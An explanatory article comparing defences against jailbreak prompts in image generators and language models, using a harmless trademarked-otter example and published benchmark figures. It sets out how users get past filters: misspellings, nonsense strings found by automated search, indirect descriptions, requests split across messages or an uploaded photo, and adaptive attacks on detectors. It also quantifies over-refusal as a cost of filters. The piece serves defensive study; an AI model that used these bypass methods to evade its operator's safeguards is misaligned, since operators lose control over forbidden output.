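# Keyword filters, meaning-based filters, adversarial training and unlearning as defences against jailbreak prompts

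## What is a jailbreak prompt, and where can a defence act?

A jailbreak prompt is a request worded to make a generative AI system produce output its operator forbids. The user relies on the wording alone and does not alter the system. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to mobile phones, where "jailbreaking" meant getting around the restrictions that Apple builds into its devices. In AI, the target may be a language model, which writes text, or an image generator. The forbidden output may be weapons instructions, sexual images or simply a picture of a character owned by a film studio.

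Four of the many proposed defences recur in both kinds of system. A keyword filter blocks a prompt that contains a listed word or pattern. A meaning-based filter is a trained classifier or language model that judges what the user is requesting, regardless of wording. Adversarial training trains a model on attacks generated against it so that it learns to resist them. Unlearning changes a trained model's weights, the numbers set during training, to remove a chosen piece of knowledge or behaviour. In image generators, the target is usually one visual concept, such as nudity or a named character, and researchers call this concept erasure.

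To compare the four defences on a harmless example, suppose a company runs an image generator and forbids pictures of Pondo, an imaginary cartoon otter in a yellow raincoat whose owner defends the trademark. A user who wants Pondo anyway may type the name, misspell it, or describe the otter without naming it. Real operators have the same problem. According to NDTV's *Google AI Tools Deny Disney Character Prompts Following Copyright Dispute*, Disney sent Google a 32-page letter in December 2025 accusing its models of acting as an unlicensed "virtual vending machine" for characters such as Darth Vader and Iron Man. By February 2026, Google's Gemini and Nano Banana were refusing to draw them.

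### From prompt to output

A language model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It produces a refusal in the same way as any other answer. Developers train the model to make the opening words of a refusal likely after a harmful request, but different wording can shift those probabilities. Because the model usually picks tokens partly at random, it may also refuse a prompt on one try and answer the same prompt on the next.

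Most current work on image jailbreaks concerns diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to a picture step by step until nothing recognisable remains, and a network learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the system reverses this process, starting from pure noise and repeatedly subtracting some of the noise the network estimates is in the current image. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used 50 of these steps for three of the generators it tested.

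An image generator's text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that steer the picture. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, write the denoising network's noise prediction at each step as ε(z | c), where z is the noisy image and c is the condition. For a text prompt, c is the text encoder's output, so the denoising network works from these numbers, not the user's words. A text encoder produces numbers for any string, even nonsense, and tends to give similar numbers to texts with related meanings.

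He et al. measured the effect on 50 popular characters. For each character, they generated 100 descriptions of about 60 words that omitted its name, and ranked them by how closely their numerical encodings matched the name's. The best-matching descriptions produced about 25 of the 50 characters, and the worst-matching produced 16. A description of an otter in a yellow raincoat can therefore lead the generator to produce Pondo even though none of the description's words are on any keyword list.

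### The path of a request

Jin, Weng and colleagues' *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark for attacks on image generators, models a protected system as a prompt checker, followed by a diffusion model and an image checker. The prompt checker either blocks a request for Pondo or passes it to the diffusion model, whose text encoder and denoising network produce a picture. The user receives the picture only if the image checker also lets it through. A language-model service can have the same layout, with a check on the written answer at the end. Some services also rewrite the prompt before generating an image. According to He and colleagues, the interface to OpenAI's DALL·E turns the user's prompt into a longer one that should comply with company policy.

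Keyword filters and meaning-based filters check prompts outside the model, while adversarial training and unlearning change the model's weights. Liu and colleagues further divide the model into the encoder and the generator, since a defender can try to keep a forbidden meaning out of the encoded prompt or alter the network that uses that encoding.

An operator can put a filter in front of a model without changing the weights, and can add Pondo's name to a list the same day the trademark owner complains. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies of prompt attacks and defences on language models, reports that such external defences may miss concealed intent, turn away harmless requests and add delay. A filter also protects only the service that runs it, because anyone who downloads the model's weights can leave the filter out. A change to the weights remains in the downloaded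 model, but making it requires access to the weights and a round of training. Jin and colleagues caution that concept erasure may leave some of the harmful content in place or make the pictures worse.

The two kinds of defence also look different to the user. If a filter catches a request for Pondo, the user gets a refusal, whereas a generator that can no longer draw Pondo should produce some other otter. Mediasat's *Google заблокировал генерацию персонажей Disney в своих нейросетях* (2026) supposes that Google removed Disney's characters from its models. But NDTV received a message to "edit your prompt and try again", which suggests a check on requests, since there would be no need to refuse a request for Darth Vader if the model could no longer draw him.

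### When an attack succeeds

Getting past the filter is only part of the attacker's task. Jin and colleagues set out the full condition. Let p be the forbidden request, p′ the reworded version that the attacker submits, and D(p′) the picture that the model makes from it. The attack succeeds only if all of the following hold:

- the prompt checker passes p′;
- the image checker passes D(p′);
- a separate judge, human or automated, finds D(p′) harmful;
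- D(p′) matches the original request p.

The last requirement compares the picture with p, not p′. If a user disguises a request for Pondo and gets a gory battle scene, the operator has a problem, but the attack on the Pondo rule has failed. In the running example, "harmful" means only that the picture shows the forbidden character.

The later requirements matter because a disguise that hides a name from a keyword filter can also hide it from the model. In tests by He and colleagues, the open image generator Playground v2.5 drew about 30 of 50 characters when their names were spelled correctly, 8 when one random letter in each name was replaced, and 1 when three letters were replaced. A keyword filter that missed all the misspellings would therefore have allowed few of the characters to be drawn. Hong and colleagues report the equivalent for language models, where a low rate of successful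 attacks can mean that the model failed to carry out the transformed request, not that it is safer. Liu and colleagues express the attacker's difficulty as an optimisation problem in which the output must be as harmful as possible while the prompt's own toxicity score stays below the level at which a filter would react.

### Five classes of prompt

The ways of asking for forbidden output fall into five classes, which overlap in practice.

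| Class | What a user who wants Pondo might do |
|---|---|
| Plain request | Name Pondo outright |
| Altered spelling or other language | Misspell the name, or ask in a language that the filter covers poorly |
| Invented words | Enter nonsense strings, found by automated search, that the text encoder maps close to Pondo |
| Indirect or figurative description | Describe the otter and its raincoat, or allude to it, without the name |
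| Split request | Spread the request over several messages, or over an uploaded picture and a line of text |

A plain request has no disguise, so strictly speaking it is the baseline rather than an attack like the other four. The comparison includes it because a defence that stops disguised prompts but lets plain ones through is of little use.

Altered spellings and translations correspond to what Hong and colleagues call obfuscation, which works because a model can decode text that a surface-level filter doesn't check for. Invented words are a more extreme case. They resemble no listed term and mean nothing to a human reader, but the text encoder maps them to the banned meaning. Attackers use a similar method on language models, attaching strings of odd tokens, found by automated search, to an otherwise plain request.

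Indirect descriptions are different because they use ordinary words in their ordinary sense. A 2024 study by He and colleagues found that Playground v2.5 drew about 60 percent of the characters tested when given their names, and about 48 percent when given descriptions without the names. DALL·E 3 blocked requests that named a character but still drew recognisable characters from some descriptions. Newer services may do better. When Google's block came into force in 2026, Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* reported that Gemini refused both explicit and subtle requests for Disney properties, though this was one outlet's informal test. With language models, this class includes prompts with implied intent, where the harmful purpose is never stated outright and the filter would have to infer it.

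Splitting a request into pieces defeats any check that looks at one piece at a time. Hong and colleagues note that screening each turn separately is not enough when the meaning builds up over a conversation. The pieces can also be in different media. According to TechRadar's *Disney acaba de desactivar las sugerencias de imágenes generadas por IA*, users found soon after Google's block that they could still get Buzz Lightyear by uploading a photograph of him and asking for a toy figure.

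None of the five classes changes the model's weights. Retraining or editing the model is a separate threat that requires far more control over the system than a user of a public service has.

### How to measure a defence

Two measures describe a filter by itself. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. If the filter flags 80 of 100 test prompts that ask for Pondo, its recall is 80 percent. If it also flags 20 of 1,000 harmless prompts, perhaps because they mention otters, its false positive rate is 2 percent.

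Even if a filter stops only 2% of harmless prompts, most of the prompts it stops can be harmless, because harmless prompts normally far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 users ask for Pondo. The filter stops 80 of them, along with 198 of the other 9,900, so about seven in ten of the users it stops wanted something permitted. Refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones is called over-refusal. A model can also over-refuse if its training has made it too cautious.

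The other two measures, the bypass rate and the attack success rate, concern attacks. The bypass rate is the share of attack prompts that pass the filters, whether or not the output is harmful. The attack success rate is the share that pass every defence and produce harmful output. If an attacker submits 50 disguised requests, 20 pass the filters and 5 of the resulting pictures show Pondo, the bypass rate is 40 percent and the attack success rate is 10 percent.

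The gap between bypass rate and success rate can be much wider in real tests. Jin and colleagues ran 400 prompts against Stable Diffusion v1.5, an older open model, behind one prompt checker and one image checker. An attack that swaps sensitive words for innocuous phrases had a bypass rate of 51.75 percent (207 prompts) but a success rate of 5.75 percent (23 prompts). Another attack, which finds its wording by trial and error, got only 7 percent of its prompts past the checks, but all of those produced a harmful picture, so its success rate was also 7 percent. The first attack therefore had about seven times the bypass rate of the second but a slightly lower success rate. A harmful picture counted as a success whether or not it matched the original request, which Jin and colleagues score separately. They also left copyright prompts out of the attack tests because human annotators could not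 reliably verify the verdicts, so the figures cannot be applied to a case like Pondo's.

Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that the rate usually measures the share of goals reached in at least one try, not the share of tries that succeed, so it rises with the number of tries per goal. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1 percent and K = 392, this comes to 98 percent. They took 392 from a published comparison in which an attack with 392 outputs per request to choose from scored 89 percent, while its rival, with only one output per request, scored 31 percent.

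Errors by the judge also distort the rate. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is the judge's recall times α, plus its false positive rate times (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50 percent and a judge that is right 80 percent of the time on each. If the judge's mistakes are mostly missed harm on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second, the measured rates are 46 and 60 percent, and the second system looks less safe even though the true rates are the same. A low rate on a fixed set of prompts also doesn't establish how well a defence would work against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it.

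## What does a keyword filter catch, and what does it miss?

A keyword filter needs only a stored list, not a trained model, so an operator can run it before anything else. A full version has four steps:

1. The filter normalises the text, which means putting it into a standard form. It changes capitals to lower case, strips accents and stray punctuation, and may replace look-alike characters, such as a zero typed for the letter o.
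2. It splits the text into words.
3. It looks up each word in the list and compares the whole text with a set of patterns. A pattern is a rule that covers many strings at once, such as a name with or without a space in the middle, or two words that are harmless separately but suspicious together.
4. If anything matches, the filter blocks the prompt. Otherwise it passes the prompt to the next check or to the model.

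Some filters skip normalisation or word splitting. In *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues describe a system whose word-level filter flags a prompt if it contains any word on a blocked list. The filter doesn't normalise spelling, so a name written with a zero in place of an "o" counts as a different word. Other filters don't split the prompt into words and instead search for each listed string anywhere in it. This substring matching catches plurals and compounds that aren't on the list, but it also flags unrelated longer words that contain the string.

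Suppose the image company from the running example lists "Pondo" and matches whole words:

| Prompt | What the filter does |
|---|---|
| "Pondo on a skateboard" | Blocks it |
| "P0ndo on a skateboard" | Blocks it only if normalising turns the zero into an o |
| "A cartoon otter in a yellow raincoat" | Passes it, because no word is on the list |
| "A Pondo woman in traditional beadwork" | Blocks it, although the Pondo are a people of South Africa |

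The company can fix each of these errors, but the fixes cause new ones. If it allows one wrong letter in a match, the filter catches more misspellings of Pondo but also blocks "Pongo", the scientific name for the orangutan genus. If it adds a pattern for "otter" and "raincoat", the filter blocks the description in the table, but it also blocks an illustrator whose own otter character wears a raincoat, and a user who writes "oilskin" still gets through. Exceptions for the Pondo people help only with phrases that someone thought of in advance. The misspellings matter least, because image generators often fail to draw a character whose name is badly misspelled.

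Word matching also ignores negation. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, has an option for listing things to leave out of a picture, described on its help page *No*. Midjourney's moderation treats each word after the option separately, so a user who asks for no "modern clothing" may get a warning, as if they had asked for a person with no clothing.

A keyword filter's failure to account for negation does less harm in an image generator than in a language model, because image generators often ignore negation too. Midjourney's own example of a bad prompt is a still life "without any fruit", and Zhao and colleagues note that a prompt saying naked running is forbidden can still produce nudity. Blocking "an otter who is not Pondo" might therefore prevent a picture of Pondo. A language model, however, can say who owns the Pondo trademark without breaking any rule, and a filter that blocks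 the name would block that question.

### Who writes the list

In February 2023, MIT Technology Review's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks porn by banning words* reported that Midjourney rejected "placenta", "fallopian tubes", "cervix" and other words for the reproductive system but accepted "liver" and "kidney". Midjourney sometimes temporarily locked out users who tried a banned word. Its founder, David Holz, called the ban a stopgap against shocking or gory pictures while the company improved its AI. He said moderators watched how people used words and what pictures resulted, and periodically adjusted the bans.

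Midjourney still blocks some text automatically, but its *Community Guidelines* say that an input that gets past the block is not necessarily allowed.

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company kept blocklists in several categories, based on its work on the previous model, its own search for risks and the results from early users. In an early trial with more than 100,000 requests, it found about 3,500 images that contained public figures, and the model sometimes drew such people when the user had not named them. OpenAI responded by extending its list of public figures. It also added refusals and a check on finished images, which can catch a picture whose prompt contained no name. It planned a separate list for living artists, which it would update as needed.

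Names are easier to list than most other things. The keyword filter that comes with *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a set of test prompts for image generators, has 440 entries for logos, 202 for political figures and 198 for cartoon characters, but only 20 for bloody content and 20 for weapons and conflict. Someone who wants to block cartoon characters can work through a catalogue of them, which isn't possible for all the ways to describe a wound.

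A further complication for image services is that some words are harmless in text but tend to produce forbidden pictures. Zhao and colleagues give the example of "zombie", which generators associate with gore. An operator who blocks the word also blocks requests for harmless pictures, such as a zombie costume for a children's party.

Regulation may also require a keyword list. China's national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, it requires services to have a keyword library that covers 17 categories of risk and to update it weekly.

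### A test on 15,750 prompts

Jin and colleagues tested a keyword filter on prompts that the people who compiled its keyword list did not choose. Their benchmark's prompt-filter test has 10,000 harmless prompts and 5,750 harmful ones. The harmless prompts all come from DiffusionDB, a large collection of requests by real users of an image generator. Of the harmful prompts, 2,000 are adversarial, meaning that they were generated with an attack method to get past filters.

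The other 3,750 harmful prompts come from sources including older research collections, the forum 4chan, the model-sharing site Civitai, Discord and Reddit. Human annotators first relabelled this material because the existing labels were unreliable. Of 8,797 prompts that their sources had presented as harmful, the annotators judged 36.8 percent to be safe or irrelevant. In I2P, a widely used research collection, they assigned 35.1 percent of the prompts to copyright infringement, a category missing from the original labels.

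The keyword filter in the test, NSFW-Word-Matcher, flagged about 896 of the 5,750 harmful prompts (a recall of 15.6 percent) and 155 of the 10,000 harmless ones (a false positive rate of 1.55 percent). Its accuracy, the share of all prompts that it sorted correctly, was 68.2 percent. A filter that let every prompt through would have scored 63.5 percent.

Jin and colleagues conclude that keyword matching causes many false positives as well as many misses. Their figures support the claim about misses, but the false positive rate of 1.55 percent is lower than that of most of the trained classifiers in the same test. Even so, if only 100 of 10,000 prompts were harmful, as in the earlier Pondo example, a filter with these rates would stop about 16 harmful prompts and 153 harmless ones. The false positives would also affect some users more than others, since someone who draws medical diagrams uses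 far more listed words than someone who draws landscapes.

Recall varied widely with the kind of content:

| Harmful prompts | Number | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse | 213 | 47.4% |
| Sexual content | 521 | 30.5% |
| Physical harm or violence | 382 | 20.9% |
| Shocking content | 594 | 18.3% |
| Copyright infringement | 313 | 11.5% |
| Harassment | 230 | 10.4% |
| Hate | 513 | 9.6% |
| Illegal activity | 482 | 8.1% |
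| Disinformation | 502 | 6.3% |
| Adversarial, with nonsense strings | about 1,000 | 13.2% |
| Adversarial, nonsense strings removed | about 1,000 | 13.6% |

The most likely explanation is vocabulary. "NSFW" stands for "not safe for work" and mostly refers to sexual or gruesome material, so a list of sexual and gruesome words will match prompts that use them openly. A request for a faked news photograph may contain only a politician's name, a place and an event, none of which belongs on a list of indecent words. Similarly, a filter that doesn't list the names of copyrighted characters can flag a request for one only if another word in the prompt matches.

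The filter's high catch rate for abuse prompts is harder to explain. Nearly all the abuse and harassment prompts came from online platforms, yet the catch rate for harassment was less than a quarter of the rate for abuse. Perhaps the abuse prompts repeat a few words on the filter's list. The category has only 213 prompts, so the result is weak evidence about abuse prompts in general.

The adversarial prompts come from an attack that uses automated search, and many contain invented words. In the second adversarial set, the makers removed every string that isn't in a dictionary. Recall hardly differed between the two sets, which makes sense because a nonsense string matches nothing on the keyword list. The filter must have caught prompts almost entirely through their ordinary words.

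Recall was also not much lower on the adversarial prompts than on the other 3,750 harmful prompts, of which the filter caught about 17 percent, based on the figures by category. An attacker would have gained little by using an automated search against this filter, since it already missed five out of six prompts from the ordinary collections.

### Would a better list help?

These results come from one general-purpose list, and a list that fits its task should do better. The keyword filter in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, for example, scored far higher on the prompts it was built for. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) includes a test that helps to separate the quality of the list from the limits of the method. A language model wrote harmful prompts, each around one concept from a list, and a substring filter used exactly that list. In a second version, a language model replaced the listed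 concept with a synonym. In a third, automated search replaced it with text that the text encoder maps to nearly the same numbers.

They did this with one list of 578 concepts and another of 145. The accuracies were:

| Version of the harmful prompts | 578 concepts | 145 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Listed concept | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Synonym | 54.9% | 48.2% |
| Text found by search | 58.7% | 49.4% |

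Half of the prompts in each test were harmless, so even a filter that flags prompts at random scores 50 percent accuracy. Accuracy is 1/2 + (r − f)/2, where r is the recall and f is the false positive rate, so r − f is twice the accuracy minus 1. This difference measures how much more often the filter flagged harmful prompts than harmless ones. For the shorter list, it was 79 percentage points when the prompts used the listed concepts. With synonyms it was about −4 points, so the filter flagged harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones.

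The filter had the right list in all of these tests, so choosing the concepts more carefully would not have prevented the drop. A substring filter cannot match text that contains none of the listed concepts. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues attribute its remaining correct hits on synonyms to luck, because the replacement was sometimes another concept on the list. This would also explain why the filter did better on synonyms with the longer list.

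An operator could keep adding synonyms to catch more prompts, but each one would also block some innocent prompts. A prompt could still describe the banned thing in ordinary words that aren't on the list. When OpenAI tested early versions of DALL·E 3, testers could get forbidden content by using what the company calls "visual synonyms", harmless words for things that look like the banned thing. OpenAI took this as evidence that a service needs several layers of defence.

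The longer list also did badly on prompts from outside the study. Its accuracy was 47.2 percent on the Unsafe Diffusion collection and 48.5 percent on I2P combined with harmless picture captions. However, the filter may have been right to pass some of the I2P prompts that counted as misses, because Jin and colleagues' annotators found more than a third of I2P's prompts to be safe or irrelevant.

### Reasons to keep a keyword filter

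A keyword filter's most obvious advantage is speed. In Jin and colleagues' test, the filter took about 1 millisecond per prompt, against 17 to 31 milliseconds for three small trained classifiers and nearly 1.4 seconds for a language model used as a checker. It can also run on an ordinary processor. A service with millions of requests a day can use it to stop the most obvious jailbreak prompts with little computation, before they reach a check that needs more.

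A keyword filter is also predictable. Unlike a language model's refusals, its result for a given text stays the same until someone edits the list. The operator can see which entry caused a block and, if the block was a mistake, remove or narrow that entry without retraining anything. An auditor can read the list, but publishing it would show users which words to avoid, so outsiders may have to infer its contents from the prompts that a service rejects.

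Unlike trained classifiers, a keyword filter is certain to catch exact names. If "Pondo" is on the list and the software works, it blocks every prompt that contains the name as written, and the company can demonstrate this to the trademark owner. A classifier trained on sexual or violent text hasn't been trained to flag a cartoon otter. In Jin and colleagues' test, three of the trained classifiers caught an even smaller share of the copyright prompts than the word matcher did, although its list wasn't written for copyright either. However, the filter is certain to catch only the name, and the owner's complaint is about pictures of the otter.

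## How much more does a filter catch when it judges meaning?

A meaning-based filter might stop a request for a cartoon otter in a yellow raincoat, which a keyword filter would miss. On the same set of 15,750 prompts, the keyword filter caught 15.6 percent of the harmful ones and the best meaning-based filter caught 90.8 percent. But the meaning-based filter also flagged more than half of the harmless prompts, so catching more harmful prompts doesn't by itself show whether it is an improvement.

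### Three designs

Developers build a small text classifier from a general language network already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. They fine-tune it, or train it further, on prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The classifier then gives each new prompt a score between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks any prompt that scores above a threshold. Because the general training gives "raincoat" and "oilskin" similar internal numbers, the classifier can react to a synonym that never appeared among the labelled prompts. However, it has learned only the kinds of harm in its labels. To cover Pondo, the company would have to collect and label requests for Pondo and for other otters, then train the classifier again.

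A large language model can act as a filter without further training. The operator writes the policy in ordinary sentences, adds the user's prompt and asks the model whether the prompt breaks the policy. The company could cover Pondo by adding a sentence that describes the character, and could include a few sample prompts with the correct verdicts. This method is slower and more expensive than a small classifier. It is also harder to adjust, because a plain yes or no leaves the operator no threshold to move.

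A detector for an image generator can check the text encoder's output, which the denoising network works from, instead of the prompt the user typed. This requires access to the encoder, which a company that runs its own generator has.

### Recall and false alarms on the same prompts

Jin and colleagues tested small classifiers, commercial moderation services and two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The table also gives each filter's approximate recall with the 2,000 attack prompts excluded, calculated from the results by category.

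| Filter | Recall | Recall without attack prompts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-Text-Classifier (small classifier) | 83.5% | 77% | 14.6% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation (commercial service) | 43.8% | 30% | 0.14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 79% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 76.6% | 69% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 89% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with examples | 86.7% | 84% | 28.7% |

NSFW-Text-Classifier caught nearly twice as many harmful prompts as OpenAI's moderation service, but it is no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. AUROC measures this ability as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50 percent is no better than chance. NSFW-Text-Classifier's AUROC was 92.3 percent and OpenAI's was 93.3 percent. The large difference in recall therefore comes mostly from the filters' different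 thresholds. An operator with access to the scores from OpenAI's service could lower the threshold to catch more harmful prompts, but would also get more false alarms.

GPT-4o, the larger language model, was stricter than GPT-4o-mini, mostly towards harmless prompts. Its recall was about 7 percentage points higher, while its false positive rate was 41 points higher. Adding examples to the instructions roughly halved both models' false positive rates and lowered their recall by 4 to 7 points. The instructions therefore matter about as much as the choice of model. Both models date from 2024, and a newer one given the same instructions could be either more accurate or stricter.

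Copyright was the hardest category for most of the filters. GPT-4o flagged 88.2 percent of the copyright prompts, but GPT-4o-mini with examples flagged 34.2 percent and OpenAI's moderation service 5.1 percent. The service also caught only 3.5 percent of harassment prompts, fewer than the keyword filter did, possibly because it judges whether the text itself is abusive, and a user can ask politely for a humiliating picture. Such a service would give Pondo very little protection unless the company using it added its own rule.

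### When one prompt in a hundred is harmful

More than a third of the test prompts were harmful, a far higher share than a public service would normally see. Suppose instead that 1,000 of 100,000 prompts are harmful and that each filter keeps the recall and false positive rate it had in the test. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts stopped | Precision |
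|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 438 | 139 | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 766 | 6,613 | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 908 | 54,262 | 1.6% |

If the company replaced OpenAI's moderation service with GPT-4o-mini, it would catch 328 more harmful prompts but block 6,474 more harmless ones, or about 20 for each extra catch. Switching from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o would catch another 142 harmful prompts and block about 336 more harmless ones for each. The first switch might be worth making if the harm is serious, but the second would make an image service useless to most of its customers.

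If a share π of prompts is harmful, a filter with recall r and false positive rate f has a precision of πr / (πr + (1 − π)f). For at least half of the flagged prompts to be harmful, f can be no higher than πr / (1 − π). With one harmful prompt in 100 and a recall of 80 percent, that limit is about 0.8 percent. With one in 1,000, it is about 0.08 percent, lower than the false positive rate of any filter in the table. Of every 100,000 prompts, even OpenAI's moderation service would then stop 44 harmful ones and 140 harmless ones.

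These calculations probably make the filters look better than they are, because the recall figures include the attack prompts, which most of the filters caught at a higher rate than harmful prompts from ordinary users.

### Why invented words leave a trace

A prompt that uses invented words matches nothing on a keyword list, but it produces a picture of Pondo only if its encoding is close to Pondo's. An attacker can disguise the text completely, but if the encoding is too far from Pondo's, the generator will draw something else.

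Even filters that check only the text do well against these prompts. In Jin and colleagues' test, NSFW-Text-Classifier caught 98.1 percent of the attack prompts that contained nonsense strings, while the keyword filter caught 13.2 percent. When the prompts contained only dictionary words, the classifier's recall fell to 93.7 percent and GPT-4o's fell from 99.1 to 87.5 percent. The nonsense that defeats a word list apparently makes a prompt easier for a trained model to detect, because gibberish stands out from the normal text in its training data.

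In 2024, Yang, Gao and colleagues, in *GuardT2I*, presented a detector that turns the encoding back into readable words. It has three parts:

1. A language model receives the encoding and writes out a sentence that describes it.
2. A word filter checks this sentence, not the user's prompt, against a list of 25 forbidden words.
3. Another model measures how similar the sentence is to the user's prompt. If the similarity is too low, the detector blocks the prompt.

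The researchers trained the language model on 10 million picture captions from a public collection. They ran each caption through the text encoder, and the model learned to reproduce the caption from its encoding e. If the caption's tokens are y₁ to yₙ, training minimises −Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, e), which raises the probability the model gives to each correct next token. The training set needed no attack prompts, but it had to include captions with sexual and violent content so that the model would learn the words to describe it.

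A harmless prompt comes back almost unchanged. In five examples printed by Yang and colleagues, the similarity between the prompt and the returned sentence was between 0.90 and 1.00. For seven disguised prompts, the returned sentence described the sexual content openly, and its similarity to what the attacker had typed was between 0.01 and 0.37.

GuardT2I's similarity check detects attacks much better than its word filter, even though the filter has plain words to check. When the researchers tested each part separately on four sets of attack prompts, the word filter had an average AUROC of only 59.7 percent and the similarity check 94.6 percent. Together they reached 95.6 percent. GuardT2I therefore mainly detects disguised prompts, which makes it strong against invented words and weaker against harmful requests in plain language. For example, it passed a request for a fake news photograph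 of Donald Trump in jail because the sentence matched the prompt and his name wasn't on the filter's list. The description of an otter in a yellow raincoat would probably pass for the same reason. GuardT2I also flagged a harmless prompt that contained the name of a South Indian language, because the model could not reproduce the rare words.

The same pattern appears when GuardT2I is compared with other filters. With its threshold set to catch 95 percent of attack prompts, GuardT2I flagged an average of 19.3 percent of harmless prompts across six sets of attacks. OpenAI's moderation service, the best of the five other filters, flagged 27.6 percent. On a set made by automated search, GuardT2I flagged 6.6 percent and OpenAI's service flagged 40.2 percent. On I2P, whose prompts people wrote by hand in ordinary words, GuardT2I flagged 35.0 percent of harmless prompts at the same catch rate.

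### A classifier on the encoding

In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) skip the translation and train a classifier on the encoding itself. The text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4, an older open generator, adds a marker to the end of each prompt and produces 768 numbers for every position in the text. The researchers found that the end marker's 768 numbers contain information from the whole prompt, so they serve as a summary.

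They then compared these summaries for three kinds of text: harmless captions, harmful prompts in ordinary words and harmful prompts with nonsense strings. On a statistical measure of distance, where 0 means two groups have the same distribution, the prompts with nonsense strings were 0.993 from the captions, and those in ordinary words were 0.496 from the captions. Nonsense strings move the encoding towards the banned meaning, but they also make it unlike the encoding of any normal sentence.

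SafeGuider's classifier is a three-layer network that turns the 768 numbers into a safety score. Qi and colleagues trained it on about 80 percent of a set of 9,275 captions, 8,585 harmful prompts in ordinary words and 2,000 harmful prompts containing nonsense strings. On four sets of sexual prompts from sources not used in training, it missed between 0.01 and 5.48 percent of prompts. It wrongly flagged 0.70 percent of captions from the collection used in training and 0.15 percent of captions from another collection.

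When SafeGuider flags a prompt, it removes words instead of refusing the request. It searches for words to drop until the encoding gets a high safety score while staying reasonably close to the original, and the generator then draws from what is left. A user whose prompt was wrongly flagged therefore still gets a picture. The search added about 12 seconds to the average time per prompt in a test where generating the picture took 65 seconds.

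The low false positive rates may not carry over to real users. All the harmless texts used in training and testing were picture captions, such as a statement that a woman is walking along a pavement. Image prompts often contain strings of style words and artists' names, as many of the harmful examples did, so the classifier may have learned partly to tell captions from prompts. One sign of this is that SafeGuider flagged 98.6 percent of the I2P prompts on themes other than sex, although Jin and colleagues' annotators judged more than a third of I2P to be safe or irrelevant. Some innocent-looking I2P prompts do produce harmful pictures, so some of these flags may be correct. A test on harmless requests from real users would help show whether the low rates hold.

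The share of harmless prompts that a filter flags can vary greatly from one test set to another. Yang and colleagues compared GuardT2I with concept erasure at a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of harmless prompts. When Qi and colleagues compared GuardT2I with SafeGuider, it flagged 73 percent of the harmless captions in one collection and 48 percent in another. NSFW Text Classifier flagged 29 and 35 percent of those captions, while apparently the same model flagged 14.6 percent of harmless prompts in Jin and colleagues' test. An operator who sets a threshold on one kind of harmless text cannot assume that it will suit another.

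Both groups also tested attackers who knew how the detector worked and adapted to it. As Yang and colleagues' attackers put more weight on fooling GuardT2I, the share of prompts that got past it rose from 33 to 71 percent, but the share of those that produced sexual pictures fell from 36 to about 13 percent. The attack success rate peaked at 16 percent, or 24 percent when the search ran for twice as long. Qi and colleagues report a maximum success rate of 1.84 percent against SafeGuider. Against either detector, the attacker has to make the encoding look harmless while keeping it harmful enough to steer the picture. But each group designed the attacks on its own detector, and an outsider with more time might find a better compromise.

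### Anthropic's filters for a language model

A language model has no separate text encoder of this kind, and its output can be harmful even when the prompt looks innocent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters that Anthropic trained to protect its Claude models, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. Both filters are language models fine-tuned for the task. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks. The researchers define a universal jailbreak as a single way of prompting that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field, such as chemical weapons.

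The training starts from a written policy, called a constitution, that lists forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it forbids content on producing a restricted chemical but permits school chemistry and the properties of cleaning products. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each entry. The developers then translate and paraphrase this material, rework it with known jailbreaks and add a large pool of ordinary harmless text. If the policy changes, they can generate new examples and retrain without collecting and labelling real prompts.

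The input filter checks the whole prompt before the model answers. It also learns to block prompts that ask for a coded answer, which the output filter might not recognise as harmful. After every token, the output filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off when the estimate passes a threshold. This check runs during the answer, so users can read harmless answers as the model writes them.

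Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 of them were active, and they submitted 113 reports over an estimated 4,720 hours. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no participant's combined reports answered more than six questions.

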